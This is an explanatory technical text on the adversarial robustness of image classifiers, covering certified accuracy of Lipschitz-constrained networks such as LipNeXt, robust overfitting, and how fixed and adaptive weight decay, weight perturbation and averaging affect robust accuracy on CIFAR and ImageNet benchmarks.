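Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If the calculation is sound, it never exceeds the true robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under an attack, which can. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for the network of the same name and for earlier networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including Cayley, AOL and BRONet. Training updates LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices directly, and the network moves information across the image by shifting features instead of using convolutions. The radii are L2 distances, and accuracies are percentages.

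| Network | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
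| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Galloway and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 95.9% clean accuracy with standard training and no robustness guarantee. The best clean accuracy in the table without generated images is 11 points lower. The largest LipNeXt comes within three points, but it has 512 million parameters and was trained with extra images from a generative model. Without those images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

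AOL shows the trade-off within this family. It certifies the most images at 108/255 of any network trained without generated images, but has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

These radii are small. Even a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, guarantees safety only against L∞ attacks of up to 1.9/255, less than a quarter of the usual limit. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for an L2 radius of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

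A certificate can also be wrong because a program computes it incorrectly. Many programs estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray exploited flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58 although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

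### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same decision boundary. In the running example, dividing by 3.62 lowers the logit margin from 1 to 0.276, but the certified radius stays at 0.195. Brau and colleagues use the phrase "certifiable but useless" for a network that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but was trained without regard to margins, because its certified radii are correct but close to zero.

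A large logit margin alone does not mean that the decision boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but the boundary was only about 0.07 away. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of just 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.24.

In such a network, if two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their margins can add up to at most √2 · D, however long training lasts. With ten classes and nine equal wrong logits, a margin of 0.34 gives the true class a probability of only 13.5%, so under cross-entropy even a correctly classified example still strongly influences training. Tanay and Griffin found the same condition in linear classifiers with a small weight norm, where the boundary moves to increase its mean distance to the data.

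Engineers can adjust this influence by dividing the logits by a temperature t before the softmax. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, dividing by t is equivalent to setting the weight norm to 1/t, so raising the temperature acts like stronger weight decay. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines showed a similar tradeoff, with a larger λ increasing both the mean distance and the test error.

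## Weight decay inside adversarial training

Weight decay is most clearly useful in practice when combined with adversarial training. In a linear classifier, adversarial training shifts the distances to the boundary, while weight decay rescales them. Galloway and colleagues proposed combining the two methods. In deep networks, much of weight decay's benefit seems to come from limiting a kind of overfitting that is rare in standard training.

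### Robust overfitting

Networks trained on unmodified images usually keep improving slightly on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the test error under 10-step PGD fell to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by epoch 200 while the error on perturbed training images kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking only clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

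The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The ImageNet row comes from a released network that they trained for longer.

| Dataset | L∞ limit | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the version of an 18-layer residual network that was most robust on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. On the larger network, stopping plain adversarial training at its best point gave a robust test error of 43.2%, as good as the 43.4% reported in the original TRADES paper.

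Rice and colleagues then tried L2 penalties on the 18-layer network, with λ ranging from the usual 0.0005 up to 5. Combined with early stopping, the best penalty gave an error of 46.4%, hardly an improvement. More weight decay could not replace early stopping. Without early stopping, the best final error was 55.2% according to the main text and 51.4% according to an appendix table, both well above 46.9%. Very strong penalties did remove robust overfitting, but only by making the network fit the training images as poorly as the test images.

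### Small changes in λ

That search started at λ = 0.0005 and went up, mostly in factors of ten. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested smaller values in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained two wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the three values of λ most common in published defences. The table gives accuracies in percent at 8/255.

| λ | WRN-34-10: clean | WRN-34-10: PGD-10 | WRN-34-10: AutoAttack | WRN-34-20: AutoAttack |
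|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 53.26 |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six points and left clean accuracy unchanged. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10, so the choice of λ mattered even with early stopping. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first and overfitted sooner. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, λ = 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. Their plots of slices through the decision boundary show larger margins at 0.0005, though slices around a few images are weaker evidence than the accuracies.

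Few other settings mattered as much as weight decay. Label smoothing added at most 0.8 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, and doubling the network's width added 1.1 at λ = 0.0005. The best λ also depends on the network. A λ of 0.0005 worked much worse than 0.00005 with several activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh.

An effect of this size can decide which defence looks better. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Four used λ = 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. The popularity of 0.0002 probably goes back to Mądry and colleagues' original code. TRADES used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, so a comparison between their published networks is partly a comparison of weight decay. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods on WRN-34-10, with these results under AutoAttack:

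| Method | λ = 0.0002 | λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 |

TRADES beats plain adversarial training by about two points when both use the same λ, but trails it by 1.25 points when each method uses the λ its advocates had used. Unequal λ also affects the comparison behind Liu and Chan's largest gain from effective margin regularization.

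### Resetting λ at every step

Ghiasi and colleagues argue that no fixed λ suits a whole training run. If λ is small, the loss gradient dominates late in training and the network overfits. If λ is large, the network cannot fit the data. Their method, adaptive weight decay, fixes the ratio between the two pulls on the weights instead. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to all the weights, without any penalty.
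2. Set λ = r · ‖gradient‖/‖w‖, where r is a constant chosen in advance, usually about 0.022.
3. Smooth λ by averaging it with its previous value, with 90% of the weight on the new one.
4. Update the weights by w ← w − α(gradient + λw).

The size of the decay term, λ‖w‖, is then always about 2.2% of the norm of the loss gradient. If the weights have norm 10 and the gradient has norm 0.5, λ is 0.0011. If the gradient doubles, so does λ. The method adds almost no computation, because training already computes the gradient and treats λ as a constant in each weight update.

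Ghiasi and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), training WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs against 7-step PGD at 8/255. They held back a tenth of the training images for early stopping. They tried 17 values of fixed λ but only nine of r, so the search did not favour their method. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the total training loss minus the penalty.

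| Dataset | Weight decay | Weight norm | Clean | AutoAttack | Training cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed, λ = 0.00089 | 35.6 | 84.31 | 45.19 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 7.1 | 87.08 | 50.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed, λ = 0.0005 | 51.3 | 60.15 | 22.53 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive | 13.4 | 61.39 | 27.15 | 1.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fixed, λ = 0.00211 | 25.6 | 47.87 | 16.73 | 2.9 |
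| Tiny ImageNet | Adaptive | 15.0 | 48.46 | 19.74 | 2.6 |

Adaptive decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three to five points on these datasets. It also raised clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on held-out images no longer declined late in training.

However, the fixed baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 52.19% with an ordinary λ of 0.0005, above the 50.03% for adaptive decay. The networks differ and Ghiasi and colleagues trained on fewer images, but training length probably matters more. Pang and colleagues stopped at 110 epochs, and the fixed baseline gets worse the longer it trains, even though Ghiasi and colleagues chose the best fixed λ separately for each length in these CIFAR-10 runs.

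| Epochs | Fixed λ, AutoAttack | Adaptive, AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 4.3 |

At 50 epochs, most of the advantage is gone. Fixed decay, used carefully and with short training, scores about 1.5 points lower.

Adaptive decay also helped outside adversarial training. Ghiasi and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and compared two networks, one with adaptive decay, that had both reached roughly 70% accuracy when trained on correct labels. The network with adaptive decay was about four points more accurate on the correctly labelled test set, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was about two points. They suggest that mislabelled images produce large gradients late in training, which raise λ just when the network would start to memorize those images. When they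 deleted 70% of the weights, CIFAR-100 networks trained with adaptive decay also lost less accuracy. They expected this because the weights were smaller, but they did not test whether that was the reason.

### Smaller weights, faster turning or less memorization

The weight norms in the table fell by up to a factor of five. Because most weights in these networks are scale-invariant, this decrease could have contributed to the gain in robustness only through the few parameters that still set the logit scale or by changing how training proceeds.

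Changing the learning rate is one way to separate these explanations. Raising either the learning rate α or the weight decay λ makes scale-invariant weights turn faster, but raising α makes them larger and raising λ makes them smaller. If small weights were what mattered, a higher learning rate should hurt.

Pang and colleagues tested batch size for another purpose, but their tests are relevant here. At a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and therefore the total decay (αλ times the number of steps). The table lists these runs beside those with smaller λ, all on WRN-34-10.

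| Change from λ = 0.0005, batch size 128, learning rate 0.1 | Total decay, relative | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0001 | 0.2 | 49.45 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.25 | 50.17 |
| λ = 0.0002 | 0.4 | 52.08 |
| Batch size 256 | 0.5 | 52.90 |
| None | 1 | 56.60 |
| Batch size 256, learning rate 0.2 | 1 | 56.09 |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 1 | 55.49 |
| Batch size 64, learning rate 0.05 | 1 | 54.86 |
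| Batch size 64 | 2 | 54.69 |

Up to a relative value of 1, robust accuracy follows total decay closely, whether λ or the number of steps changed. At batch size 512, raising the learning rate fourfold added 5.3 points of robust accuracy, even though it would make the normalized weights about 40% larger at equilibrium. This is evidence, though not proof, against small weights as the cause of robustness, because the learning rate also affects other aspects of training and these figures come from PGD-10, not AutoAttack.

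The same arithmetic suggests what adaptive decay does differently. With momentum β, scale-invariant weights stop growing or shrinking when 2(1 − β)λ‖w‖² = α‖gradient‖², provided successive gradients are unrelated. Substituting the adaptive rule for λ gives

αλ = 2(1 − β)r².

With β = 0.9 and r = 0.022, the right side is 0.000097. At the starting learning rate of 0.1, λ is 0.00097, close to the 0.00089 that Ghiasi and colleagues found best among fixed values. As the learning rate falls toward zero, a fixed λ removes a smaller fraction of the weights at each step. Adaptive decay raises λ to compensate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 it would be 0.0097. Adaptive decay therefore keeps shrinking the weights and keeps their direction changing in the phase when robust overfitting usually begins.

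This idealized calculation treats the whole network as one scale-invariant vector, but it fits another of Ghiasi and colleagues' findings. In standard training on CIFAR-100, raising the learning rate to 1 left the network with fixed decay almost 70 points less accurate than the one with adaptive decay. In the formula, αλ does not depend on α, so adaptive decay offsets a badly chosen learning rate. However, they also tried LARS, an optimizer that adapts the learning rate of each layer, and saw no improvement, which points the other way, though they give no figures.

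There is good evidence that memorization is involved. Adaptive decay gained only half a point on CIFAR-10 when both training and attack used 2/255, compared with almost five at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the fixed-decay baseline did not overfit, adaptive and fixed decay performed comparably. On CIFAR-100, the network with fixed decay practically memorized the perturbed training images, reaching a training cross-entropy of 0.01, compared with 1.5 under adaptive decay.

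Tiny ImageNet doesn't fit this account, because the adaptive network fitted its training images better than the fixed one and was still more robust. The best fixed λ there was large, so the fixed network may have been underfitting. Less memorization and faster turning are also compatible explanations, because weights that keep turning have less chance to settle on the details of single images. Testing whether adaptive decay adds anything more would require tuning the fixed baseline's learning-rate schedule as carefully as its λ. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the initial rate at 0.1 and tuned only the decay.

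### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Two other remedies act on the weights without shrinking them. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, applies adversarial training to the weights as well as the images. Each step moves the weights a little in a direction that raises the loss on the perturbed images, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. Training thus favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The size of each layer's perturbation is proportional to the layer's norm, so rescaling a layer doesn't make the perturbation more or less severe.

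Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the weights from many points in training and uses the result as the final network. The averaging smooths out the late steps in which the network fits individual images.

Ghiasi and colleagues compiled AutoAttack results for WRN-32-10. On CIFAR-10, AWP had 53.08% accuracy, against 48.46% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it was barely ahead, at 25.16% against 24.76%. Adaptive decay reached 54.04% on CIFAR-10 and 29.70% on CIFAR-100, but it was combined with ASAM, an optimizer that, like AWP, perturbs the weights before computing each gradient. The ranking is uncertain because the AWP and plain training figures come from another paper with its own settings.

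In runs with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, tuning the fixed λ was enough to get more than half of the seven-point gain that adaptive weight decay achieved. With ASAM, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.55% with a fixed λ of 0.0005, 26.38% with a fixed λ of 0.00281, and 29.54% with adaptive decay. A recipe with weight averaging, TRADES and stronger data augmentation reached 29.80% on the same architecture, in 400 epochs instead of 100.

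### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranked a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The 75.28% given earlier as the highest figure belongs to MeanSparse, a modified version of one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks. A stronger attack designed for the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so the 75.28% was too high.

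These results suggest roughly how much each change contributes to robust accuracy. With standard training at ordinary values of λ, Liu and Chan's CIFAR-10 network had less than 1% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training with the weakest of the three common settings, λ = 0.0001, gave Pang and colleagues 46.43% under AutoAttack. Raising λ to 0.0005 added 5.8 points, bringing their network close to the mean of 53.44% that Bunzel calculated for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. The top model on the leaderboard scored 21.5 points higher than Pang and colleagues' improved network, and used a much larger architecture, WideResNet-94-16, and 300 million synthetic training images.

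These steps are not a controlled experiment, since the recipes differ in other ways, but smaller comparisons also suggest that data has a strong influence. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier cut the 18-layer network's lowest robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. No L2 penalty came close to that. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 27% to 30% that adaptive decay reached without them.

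The leaderboard lists each network's architecture and extra data but not its λ. Pang and colleagues recommend 0.0005 for CIFAR-10, while Ghiasi and colleagues, searching at 8/255, mostly found that somewhat larger fixed values, between 0.0009 and 0.002, worked best. With far more training images there should be less to memorize, so the best λ may differ. The scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits* predict that more data and computation will not close the gap entirely, because current techniques level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation.
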